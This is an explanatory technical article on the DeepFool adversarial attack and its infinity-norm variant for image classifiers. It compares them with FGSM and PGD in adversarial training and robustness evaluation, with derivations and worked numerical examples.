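# DeepFool and its infinity-norm variant in adversarial training, compared with the fast gradient sign method

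## Adversarial examples, two ways to search for them, and training on them

DeepFool is an algorithm that finds small changes to an image that make an image classifier label it differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed it mainly as a way to measure how robust a classifier is at a given image, using the size of the smallest change that fools it. They compared it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and faster algorithm that takes a single step of the same length for every image. DeepFool instead estimates how far each image is from the nearest point where the label changes, and steps that far.

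Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the procedure that produces it an attack. Attacks can be used to test finished networks and to supply training images. A network trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels can become much harder to fool, depending on the attack. Experiments are needed to determine whether fitting the step length to each image trains a better network than using the same length for every image.

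### Logits, boundaries and margins

An image enters the classifier as a vector $x$ with one number for each colour value of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $x$ has 3,072 coordinates. The network turns $x$ into one raw score per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest one:

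$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

Suppose a network gives a picture a logit of 5.1 for cat, 4.3 for dog and less than 2 for everything else. It classifies the picture as a cat, with a lead of 0.8. Changing the pixel values changes this lead, which falls to zero at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point of that boundary. Because the margin is a distance between images rather than a difference between logits, a lead of 0.8 can go with a large margin if the logits change slowly around the image, or a tiny one if they change steeply.

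An adversarial perturbation is a vector $r$ that changes the prediction when added to the image, so that $\hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the term only for the smallest such vector. Most other authors use it for any $r$ below an agreed size that makes the network miss the true label $y$. The two conventions also differ on images that the network already misclassifies. These need no perturbation to miss the true label, but they do need a nonzero one to change the prediction.

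"Smallest" means nothing until one picks a norm, that is, a measure of the length of $r$:

- The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. For $r = (3, -4, 0)$ it is $3 + 4 + 0 = 7$.
- The $\ell_2$ or Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squares, here $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 0} = 5$.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, here 4.

The vector $(4, 4, 4)$ also has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 4, although its $\ell_1$ norm is 12 and its $\ell_2$ norm is about 6.9. Once one pixel has changed by 4, changing the others by up to 4 does not increase the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so attacks in this norm typically change nearly every pixel.

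### The smallest perturbation, or the worst one of a given size

DeepFool belongs to the minimum-norm attacks, which try to solve

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

The answer is a distance for each image, namely its margin. FGSM belongs to the fixed-budget attacks. Here the researcher chooses a radius $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the attack searches the $\varepsilon$-ball, the set of all perturbations no larger than $\varepsilon$, for the one that does the most harm:

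$$\max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+r, y)$$

$L$ is normally the network's training loss, the cross-entropy $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. The attack tests one radius, and the result is whether it found a misclassified image in the ball of that radius.

The loss is only a proxy for misclassification. With ten classes, a loss above $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ means the true class has a probability below one tenth, so some other class must have a higher probability. A loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means the true class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is correct. Between those values, the loss alone does not determine whether the input is misclassified.

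Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice for a large network. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of the same name, notes that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that none exists, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Minimum-norm attacks can also overestimate robustness, because the distance they return may be longer than the true minimum but never shorter.

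Distances carry more information than passes and fails, because they give robust accuracy at every radius at once. Take five test images with distances of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 15, in units of one pixel level, where the 0 belongs to an image that the network gets wrong without any help. At radius 0 four of the five are right, which is the ordinary clean accuracy of 80%. At radius 4 three survive (60%), and at radius 8 two (40%). In general, for $N$ images with distances $d(x_i)$,

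$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,d(x_i) > \varepsilon\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A fixed-budget attack at radius 8 would also return 40%, at best, and would leave open whether the two survivors give way at 9 or at 90.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue from this that researchers should report the whole curve, because the curves of two networks can cross. When they changed the $\ell_2$ radius from the usual one on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

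Keeping the individual distances matters, though, because their average can mislead about robustness at any given radius. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarized theirs as the mean of $\|r\|_2 / \|x\|_2$ over the test set. If every image of one network has a margin of 7, and a second network has half its images at 1 and half at 13, the averages are equal, but at radius 8 the first network has a robust accuracy of 0% and the second has 50%.

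### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss in the ball around it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+r, y) \right]$$

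The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack again. The outer minimum is training. One step of it goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, say 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights still and run the attack on each image. This uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and yields a perturbation $r$ for each image.
3. Feed the network $x + r$ with the original label $y$ and compute the loss.
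4. Take the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating $r$ as a constant, and update the weights.
5. Throw the perturbations away. When the same image comes round again, the attack starts afresh against a network that has changed in the meantime.

Step 4 needs justification because $r$ also depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which guarantees for continuously differentiable functions that the negative gradient at the inner maximum is a descent direction for the outer problem. The assumptions don't hold in practice, because real networks have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in their experiments.

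For step 2 the usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the $\varepsilon$-ball and takes a step of length $\alpha$ along the sign of the loss gradient. It then projects the result back into the ball, which in the $\ell_\infty$ norm just means clipping every coordinate to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$:

$$r^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left( r^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x + r^t, y) \right)$$

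PGD repeats this a set number of times, and the number goes into the name, so PGD-20 makes 20 steps.

The evidence that PGD is a strong attack was empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima of the loss. On CIFAR-10 they trained a network with seven-step PGD (PGD-7), and it kept 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore make the network look about ten points more robust than testing with PGD-20.

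Seven-step PGD training is slow because each weight update requires seven extra forward and backward passes through the network. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) describe PGD training as an order of magnitude slower than standard training. A one-step attack would avoid most of the extra computation, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to stronger attacks partway through training.

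A minimum-norm attack does not solve the inner problem. It stops at the boundary, where the true class ties with a rival and the loss can be as low as 0.69, while a fixed-budget attack continues past the boundary as long as the loss keeps rising. If an image's margin exceeds $\varepsilon$, the minimum-norm example also lies outside the ball. Training on DeepFool examples therefore differs from the procedure in the formula, and the formula gives no reason to expect it to do better or worse.

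### 8/255, AutoAttack and current practice

Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most code divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The usual $\ell_\infty$ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attack can then change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 levels in either direction, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers chose such radii because the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. For $\ell_2$ attacks on the same images, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use a radius of 0.5. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 levels has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times that radius, so robust accuracies at the two radii are not comparable.

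For the final test, most papers now use AutoAttack rather than PGD alone. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step length, a minimum-norm attack (FAB), and a random search that needs no gradients (Square Attack). All settings are fixed in advance, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

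Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks. For the network from Mądry and colleagues, the drop was modest, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

The cross-entropy loss caused much of the trouble elsewhere. When a network is almost certain of the true class, the gradient of that loss is nearly zero and too small to guide PGD. One defence with 81.30% clean accuracy had a measured robust accuracy of 79.67% under the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the full ensemble. Multiplying all logits by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any prediction or any input's distance to the decision boundary. Croce and Hein therefore used a loss based on differences between logits, scaled so that such a constant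 cancels out. Averaged over their $\ell_\infty$ networks, this change lowered the measured robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%, much more than the automatic step length did.

These tools are still standard. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) compares its method with networks trained on a ten-step attack at 8/255, and tests them with PGD-20 in steps of 2/255. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a PreAct-ResNet-18, a mid-sized network common in training experiments, after training with ten-step PGD. The ten leaderboard networks in *Auto-ART* (2026), some of them far larger, score from 43.21% to 70.69%. *Auto-ART* also still uses DeepFool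 as one of its two $\ell_2$ attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) matched robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust networks were still 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

AutoAttack's accuracy figures, like those from any other attack, are upper bounds on a network's robust accuracy. On RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, one network scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, but other attacks have lowered its score to 42.25%.

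Studies also differ on how much minimum-norm attacks add to such tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left FAB out of AutoAttack because it posed no threat to the networks under test. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles using only minimum-norm attacks, and in the $\ell_\infty$ norm these ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences. The two results are compatible, since FAB is a single attack and the ensembles combine several, but they suggest not relying on any single minimum-norm attack, including DeepFool, to measure a margin.

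## How DeepFool steps to the nearest boundary

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the shortest step to the resulting linear boundary, and takes that step. If the label has not changed, it repeats the process from the new point. For a linear classifier, the first step gives the exact distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from that case, with two classes and the Euclidean norm, then extend the method to curved boundaries and finally to many classes.

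### A flat boundary between two classes

A two-class classifier needs only one output, which we can think of as the difference between two logits. If the classifier is affine, the output is $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and its sign gives the class. The decision boundary is the hyperplane where $f(x) = 0$, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat 3,071-dimensional surface for a CIFAR-10 image.

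Adding $r$ to the image $x_0$ changes the output by $w^\top r$, so $r$ reaches the boundary if $w^\top r = -f(x_0)$. Infinitely many vectors satisfy this equation. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $|w^\top r| \le \|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$, sets a minimum length for all of them:

$$\|r\|_2 \ge \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Only a vector parallel to $w$ attains this minimum, which leaves a single solution:

$$r_* = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

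The formula divides by the norm of $w$ twice, once to turn $w$ into a direction of length 1 and once to turn the output into a distance. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ at the point $(4, 2)$. The output there is 10 and $\|w\|_2$ is 5, so the boundary is 2 away. The perturbation is $-\frac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (-1.2, -1.6)$. Adding it gives $(2.8, 0.4)$, where the output is $8.4 + 1.6 - 10 = 0$. This new point is the orthogonal projection of the original point onto the hyperplane.

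### Curved boundaries and the overshoot

The output of a neural network has no fixed $w$. It has a gradient $\nabla f(x)$ with respect to the pixels, which varies from image to image. DeepFool linearises the output at the current point $x_i$ and looks for the shortest $r_i$ that brings the linearised output to zero:

$$\min_{r_i} \|r_i\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i)^\top r_i = 0$$

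This is the flat problem again with $\nabla f(x_i)$ in place of $w$, so the same formula solves it:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla f(x_i)$$

The new point lies exactly on the boundary of the linear approximation but usually not on the real one.

To see how the remaining error behaves in one dimension, let $f(x) = x^2 - 2$ and start at $x = 2$. The nearest boundary is at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41421$. In one dimension, the formula divides the output by the slope and subtracts the result from $x$.

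| Steps taken | $x_i$ | $f(x_i)$ | Slope | Distance to $\sqrt{2}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | 0.0069 | 2.833 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1.4142 | 0.000006 | 2.828 | 0.000002 |

The iterates approach the boundary very quickly but never cross it. The curve bends upwards, so each tangent lies below it and reaches zero slightly before the curve does. In exact arithmetic, $f(x_i)$ stays positive at every step, so the label never changes and the attack never succeeds.

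Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the total perturbation by $1 + \eta$, where the overshoot $\eta$ is 0.02 in their experiments. In the example, the total perturbation after two steps is $-0.5833$. The overshoot lengthens it to $-0.595$, so the final point is 1.405. The output there is about $-0.026$, so the label has changed. The same overshoot after only one step would not have changed the label, because it leads to 1.49, where the output is still positive.

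Starting from the other side of the same boundary, DeepFool steps too far even before the overshoot is applied. At $x = 1$ the output is $-1$ and the slope is 2, so the first step leads to 1.5, where the output is positive and the algorithm stops. The nearest boundary point is 0.414 away, so the step of 0.5 is 21% longer than necessary, and the overshoot lengthens it further. Whether DeepFool stops just short of the boundary or well past it therefore depends on which way the function curves between the image and the boundary.

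### More than two classes

With more than two classes, there are several boundaries. Suppose again that all the logits are affine. For each class $k$ other than the predicted one, let $f'_k$ be its logit minus the predicted class's logit, and let $w'_k$ be the gradient of that difference. Every $f'_k$ starts negative because the predicted class has the highest logit. The prediction changes when one of them rises above zero.

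Each rival class therefore contributes one hyperplane, on which it ties with the predicted class. Together the hyperplanes enclose the region where the prediction stays the same. This region is a convex polyhedron, a body with flat faces, though it may extend to infinity in some directions. To change the label, the perturbation has to carry the image out of the polyhedron, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. By the two-class formula, the distance to the hyperplane of class $k$ is $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$, so DeepFool selects the class

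$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \neq \hat{k}(x_0)} \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_2}$$

and projects the image onto its hyperplane. Some of the hyperplanes may not touch the polyhedron at all, because other hyperplanes cut them off. These can't cause a wrong choice, since a straight line from the image to such a hyperplane crosses a nearer one first.

Consider a classifier with three classes, where A is the predicted class and the inputs have two coordinates:

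| Rival class | $f'_k$ | $w'_k$ | $\|w'_k\|_2$ | Distance | Perturbation to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | −2 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.40 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| C | −1.9 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0.38 | (0.38, 0) |

Class C is nearer, so the step is $(0.38, 0)$. This raises $f'_C$ to $-1.9 + 5 \times 0.38 = 0$, so C ties with A. It also raises $f'_B$ to $-2 + 3 \times 0.38 = -0.86$, which leaves B well behind A. The overshoot lengthens the step to $(0.3876, 0)$, which puts C ahead of A by 0.038 and changes the prediction to C.

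C also had the smaller logit gap here, but the choice depends on the gradient as well as the gap. If the gradient for B were twice as steep, $(6, 8)$ instead of $(3, 4)$, the distance to B would be only 0.20, and DeepFool would step towards B even though B's logit is further behind. The infinity-norm variant measures these distances differently and can pick another class.

For a real network the region of the predicted class has curved walls. At each iteration DeepFool approximates it by the polyhedron

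$$\tilde{P}_i = \bigcap_{k} \left\{ x : f'_k + {w'_k}^{\top}(x - x_i) \le 0 \right\},$$

where $f'_k$ and $w'_k$ are the values at the current point $x_i$. It then moves to the nearest face of this polyhedron. The nearest class may change from one iteration to the next, so a path can begin towards "dog" and end in "deer". The comparison is always with the class that the network predicted for the original image.

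### The full loop

The complete $\ell_2$ algorithm takes an image $x_0$ and a network, and works as follows:

1. Record the class $\hat{k}(x_0)$ that the network predicts for the image, and set $i = 0$.
2. For every other class $k$, compute the logit difference $f'_k$ and its gradient $w'_k$ at $x_i$.
3. Select the class $\hat{l}$ with the smallest $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$.
4. Compute the step $r_i = \dfrac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_2^2}\, w'_{\hat{l}}$ and set $x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$.
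5. If the network still predicts $\hat{k}(x_0)$ at $x_{i+1}$, increase $i$ by one and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.
6. Add up all the steps and multiply the sum by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$. The result is the perturbation $\hat{r}$.

The logits and their gradients determine how far each step goes, so the loop needs no preset step length or budget. It also does not use the true label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loop usually needs fewer than three iterations to fool a network.

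If these steps are followed literally, the loop tests the label in step 5, before step 6 lengthens the perturbation. On the example $x^2 - 2$ from $x = 2$, it would therefore run until rounding errors stopped it. On an affine classifier, the first step produces an exact tie, and whether the loop ends depends on how the code breaks ties. Testing the lengthened point, $x_0 + (1+\eta)\sum_i r_i$, at every iteration fixes this. In the one-dimensional example, the loop then stops after two steps, at 1.405.

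*deepfool.py*, a PyTorch implementation of DeepFool, has a default limit of 50 iterations and a default overshoot of 0.02, which it describes as a termination criterion that prevents vanishing updates. CleverHans, a library of attacks, also has settings for the overshoot and the maximum number of iterations. It adds a minimum and a maximum for clipping, which can keep pixel values within their valid range. The original pseudocode has no such constraint, so its output may contain values that no image file could store.

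Step 2 takes the most computation because it requires a separate gradient for every class. That is manageable with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but much less so with the 1,000 classes of the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested their attack. CleverHans therefore considers only a set number of classes with the highest logits, ten by default in *deepfool.py*. This shortcut can miss the nearest boundary if a class with a low logit has a very steep gradient. In the affine case, the returned distance is then too long.

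### Newton's method with more unknowns than equations

The one-dimensional example is Newton's method for finding roots, which solves $f(x) = 0$ by following the tangent to where it reaches zero and starting again from that point. DeepFool solves the same equation for an image, with thousands of unknowns instead of one.

When a linearised system has as many equations as unknowns, it normally has exactly one solution, and Newton's method steps to it. With a single equation, the solutions form a whole hyperplane, so the method needs a rule for picking one. DeepFool uses the natural rule of taking the solution closest to the current point. *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems* (Walker and Watson, 1990), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cite for the convergence analysis, studies this method as the normal flow algorithm. Each step is normal (perpendicular) to the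 level set through the current point, which is the set of all points where the function has the same value. On a hillside, this would mean always walking at right angles to the contour line.

*Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method* (Polyak and Tremba, 2017) gives a formula for the step for one equation in $n$ variables, and in the Euclidean norm it is identical to DeepFool's two-class update. Polyak and Tremba note that the step resembles gradient descent, but gradient descent looks for a minimum, while their method looks for a zero of $f$, which is not its minimum. Their step can therefore go along the gradient or against it, depending on the sign of $f$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also say that their two-class algorithm can be interpreted as gradient descent with a step size that adapts automatically at each iteration. They describe the multiclass version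 as similar to sequential convex programming, a family of methods that replace curved constraints with linear ones at every step.

The link to Newton's method explains why so few iterations are enough. Walker and Watson prove that the method converges to a solution if $|f(x_0)|$ is small enough and the function is sufficiently smooth. Convergence is quadratic if the gradient is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the difference between the gradients at two points is at most a constant times the distance between the points. Each error is then at most a constant times the square of the previous one. The table for $x^2 - 2$ shows this pattern, with errors of 0.586, 0.086, 0.0025 and 0.000002. Levin and Ben-Israel (2001), in *Directional Newton methods in n variables*, show that convergence is still quadratic when the steps follow directions near the gradient.

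Newton's method can also fail from a bad starting point, and DeepFool, which always takes the full Newton step, shares this weakness. Polyak and Tremba reduce the problem by damping the method, taking only a fraction of the Newton step far from a solution and full steps once the function value is small enough. Their simplest rule for choosing the fraction requires knowing how steep and how curved the function is, while other versions estimate this as they run.

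### When the iterations converge

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *SuperDeepFool*, which has an author in common with the original DeepFool paper, state a convergence result for the two-class update. It has the following assumptions:

- The output $f$ is continuously differentiable, and its gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant $\beta$. The constant limits how strongly the function can curve.
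- A ball of radius $R$ around the image $x_0$ contains at least one boundary point, where $f = 0$.
- The norm of the gradient is at least $\zeta$ everywhere in this ball, so the function has no flat spots there.
- The radius satisfies $R < (\zeta / \beta)^2$.

The conclusion is that repeated DeepFool steps converge to a point on the decision boundary.

The proof is short. A full step cancels the linear part of $f$, so whatever remains is due to curvature. If $s_n$ is the length of step $n$, then $|f(x_n)| \le \frac{\beta}{2} s_n^2$. The next step is $|f(x_n)|$ divided by the norm of the gradient, hence

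$$s_{n+1} \le \frac{\beta}{2\zeta}\, s_n^2.$$

If a step is shorter than $2\zeta/\beta$, the next one is shorter still, and the steps soon shrink to nothing.

The last assumption can't be right as printed. The ratio $\zeta/\beta$ is a length, so the condition compares a length with a squared length, and whether it holds depends on the units. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 rather than from 0 to 1 makes the condition 255 times easier to satisfy, although DeepFool produces the same images either way.

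A one-dimensional counterexample is $f(x) = \arctan(x/255)$ from $x_0 = 510$, with $R = 511$. The root at 0 lies in the ball, and $(\zeta/\beta)^2$ is about 531, so all the assumptions hold. But the updates lead from 510 to about −902, then to 3,557, and further away each time. The first step already leaves the ball, where the lower bound on the gradient no longer applies, and the proof doesn't rule this out. (As an attack, DeepFool would stop at −902 because the sign has changed. It would have travelled about 1,412 to cross a boundary 510 away.)

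Polyak and Tremba give a version of the result with consistent units. In the same notation, it requires

$$\delta = \frac{\beta\, |f(x_0)|}{2\zeta^2} < 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2\zeta}{\beta}\left(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^4 + \delta^8 + \dots\right) \le R.$$

The second condition keeps all the iterates inside the ball. For $x^2 - 2$ these conditions hold at $x = 1.5$ with a radius of 0.2, where $\delta$ is about 0.037 and the left side of the second inequality is about 0.10. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the iterations also converge from $x = 2$, where the conditions fail for every radius.

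Even the corrected result has little bearing on DeepFool applied to an image classifier. It covers only two classes, while the multiclass algorithm may switch its target between iterations. It also assumes a gradient that changes gradually, but many networks use rectified linear units, which output the larger of zero and their input. The gradient of such a network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no constant $\beta$ exists. Finally, DeepFool doesn't run to convergence when used as an attack. *Revisiting DeepFool* (Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, notes that the attack typically stops after fewer than four iterations, at a point that may not lie on the boundary.

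### A boundary point, but not necessarily the nearest

If the iterations converge, they are guaranteed only to reach a point on the boundary. Polyak and Tremba state that they cannot guarantee the solution closest to the starting point, and they leave an algorithm for finding it to future research. Walker and Watson note that the solutions of such an equation are generally not isolated, so no particular one can be identified in advance as the limit.

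DeepFool is a greedy algorithm. Each iteration finds the shortest step from the current point $x_i$ to the boundary of the current polyhedron, without checking whether the total distance from $x_0$ is as short as possible. If the steps point in different directions, together they don't form a shortest path.

For example, suppose DeepFool starts at $(2, 1)$ with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 - 1$, whose boundary is a hyperbola. The output there is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 2)$, so the first step leads to $(1.8, 0.6)$. The gradient at that point is $(0.6, 1.8)$, and the second step leads to about $(1.787, 0.560)$, which is almost exactly on the boundary. The total perturbation is 0.489 long. The nearest boundary point is about $(1.867, 0.536)$, at a distance of 0.483, so DeepFool's perturbation is roughly 1% too long even before the overshoot is added.

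The shortest perturbation to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient at the point where it arrives. (If it met the boundary at a slant, moving its endpoint slightly along the boundary would shorten it.) DeepFool's perturbation in the example is about 8.5 degrees off, so it isn't optimal. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues emphasise that their proposition does not cover this right-angle condition, and their attack, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection step designed to bring the perturbation closer to meeting it.

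Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation. They argue from experiments that its perturbations are very small and probably close to the minimum. How close they come on real networks has to be measured, and the 1% from the hyperbola can't be assumed to be typical.

### Choosing the target class

DeepFool as published is an untargeted attack, which means that any change of label counts as success. The attacker can't choose the new label because DeepFool moves toward the nearest boundary, and any rival class may lie behind it. In the three-class example, it always moves toward C.

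An attacker who wants a particular label $t$ could skip the selection in step 3, always use $f'_t$ and $w'_t$, and continue until the network predicts $t$. In the example, an attack aimed at B would take the step $(0.24, 0.32)$, of length 0.40 instead of 0.38. At that point B ties with the original class, and C still scores lower than both, since $f'_C$ has risen only to $-1.9 + 5 \times 0.24 = -0.7$. In other cases a third class may score higher than the target after the step, which is why the attack continues until the network predicts $t$ instead of stopping when the label changes.

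Aiming at one class can require a much larger perturbation on a real network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built a targeted version of SuperDeepFool around a targeted DeepFool step and ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, against a network with ordinary training. The median $\ell_2$ perturbation was 0.22, twice the untargeted version's 0.11. The targeted attack succeeded on 98.2% of the images, compared with 100% for the untargeted version. They don't explain why it fails to converge on the rest.

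## The infinity-norm variant

The DeepFool loop described so far searches for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length. Most robustness tests on CIFAR-10 instead limit the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single colour value, usually to 8/255. The shortest perturbation in one norm is often not the shortest in the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give an $\ell_\infty$ version, which keeps the loop but changes the formulas for the distance to each boundary and for the step.

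### The shortest step to a flat boundary

Take one rival class with logit difference $f'$ and gradient $w'$. To reach the linearised boundary, a perturbation $r$ has to raise $f'$ to zero, so it must satisfy $w'^\top r = |f'|$. If no coordinate of $r$ is larger than $t$ in absolute value, coordinate $j$ can contribute at most $|w'_j|\,t$ to this sum. All the coordinates together contribute at most $t\,\|w'\|_1$. That is a special case of Hölder's inequality:

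$$|w'^\top r| \le \|w'\|_1 \, \|r\|_\infty$$

Every perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore satisfies

$$\|r\|_\infty \ge \frac{|f'|}{\|w'\|_1}.$$

To attain this minimum, each coordinate has to contribute as much as it can. It must move by the full length, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$r = \frac{|f'|}{\|w'\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w')$$

This $r$ does reach the boundary, because $w'^\top \mathrm{sign}(w')$ equals $\|w'\|_1$. The sign of zero is taken as zero, so a pixel value with zero gradient doesn't change. Changing it by any amount up to the step length would not make the perturbation larger in this norm, so the $\ell_\infty$ solution, unlike the $\ell_2$ solution, isn't always unique.

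### One update for every norm

The $\ell_p$ norm of a vector is $\left(\sum_j |r_j|^p\right)^{1/p}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is its limit as $p$ grows. Hölder's inequality pairs each $p$ with a second exponent $q = p/(p-1)$ and bounds $|w'^\top r|$ by $\|w'\|_q \|r\|_p$. Mathematicians call the $\ell_q$ norm the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The distance to the boundary in the $\ell_p$ norm is then $|f'| / \|w'\|_q$, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the step

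$$r = \frac{|f'|}{\|w'\|_q^q}\; |w'|^{q-1} \odot \mathrm{sign}(w'),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and the absolute value and the power also apply to each coordinate separately.

For $p = 2$, $q$ is also 2, and the product $|w'| \odot \mathrm{sign}(w')$ equals $w'$, which gives the usual $\ell_2$ step $|f'|\,w' / \|w'\|_2^2$. For $p = \infty$, $q$ is 1, and $|w'|^{0}$ turns every nonzero coordinate into 1, so only the signs remain, which gives the $\ell_\infty$ step above.

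The paper gives the range of $p$ as $[1, \infty)$, but the formula includes infinity and excludes 1, where computing $q$ would mean dividing by zero. As $p$ approaches 1, the step concentrates on the coordinate with the steepest gradient, and the distance approaches $|f'|$ divided by the size of that gradient. FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, ranks rival classes by the same ratios. The version in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, divides the logit difference by the sum of absolute gradients for $\ell_\infty$, by the gradients' Euclidean norm for $\ell_2$, and by the largest absolute gradient for $\ell_1$.

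### Why the norm can change the target class

In the three-class example from the previous section, A is the predicted class. Class B has $f'_B = -2$ and gradient $(3, 4)$, and class C has $f'_C = -1.9$ and gradient $(5, 0)$.

| Norm of the perturbation | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest class | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_1$ | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.38 | C | (0.38, 0) |
| $\ell_2$ | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.38 | C | (0.38, 0) |
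| $\ell_\infty$ | 2/7 = 0.286 | 0.38 | B | (0.286, 0.286) |

The $\ell_\infty$ variant steps towards B, whereas $\ell_2$ DeepFool steps towards C. After the $\ell_\infty$ step, $f'_B$ is $-2 + 7 \times 0.286 = 0$, so B ties with A, while C is still 0.47 behind. Overshooting by 2% puts B ahead of A by 0.04.

The distance to C is 0.38 in every norm because only the first coordinate affects C's logit difference. Both coordinates affect B's. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, changing the second coordinate by as much as the first does not make the perturbation larger, so B is closer than it is in the $\ell_2$ norm. The nearest boundary is the first one touched by a shape growing around the image. In the $\ell_2$ norm the shape is a circle, which touches C's line first. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is a square, and its corner at $(0.286, 0.286)$ touches B's slanted line before its side reaches C's vertical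 line.

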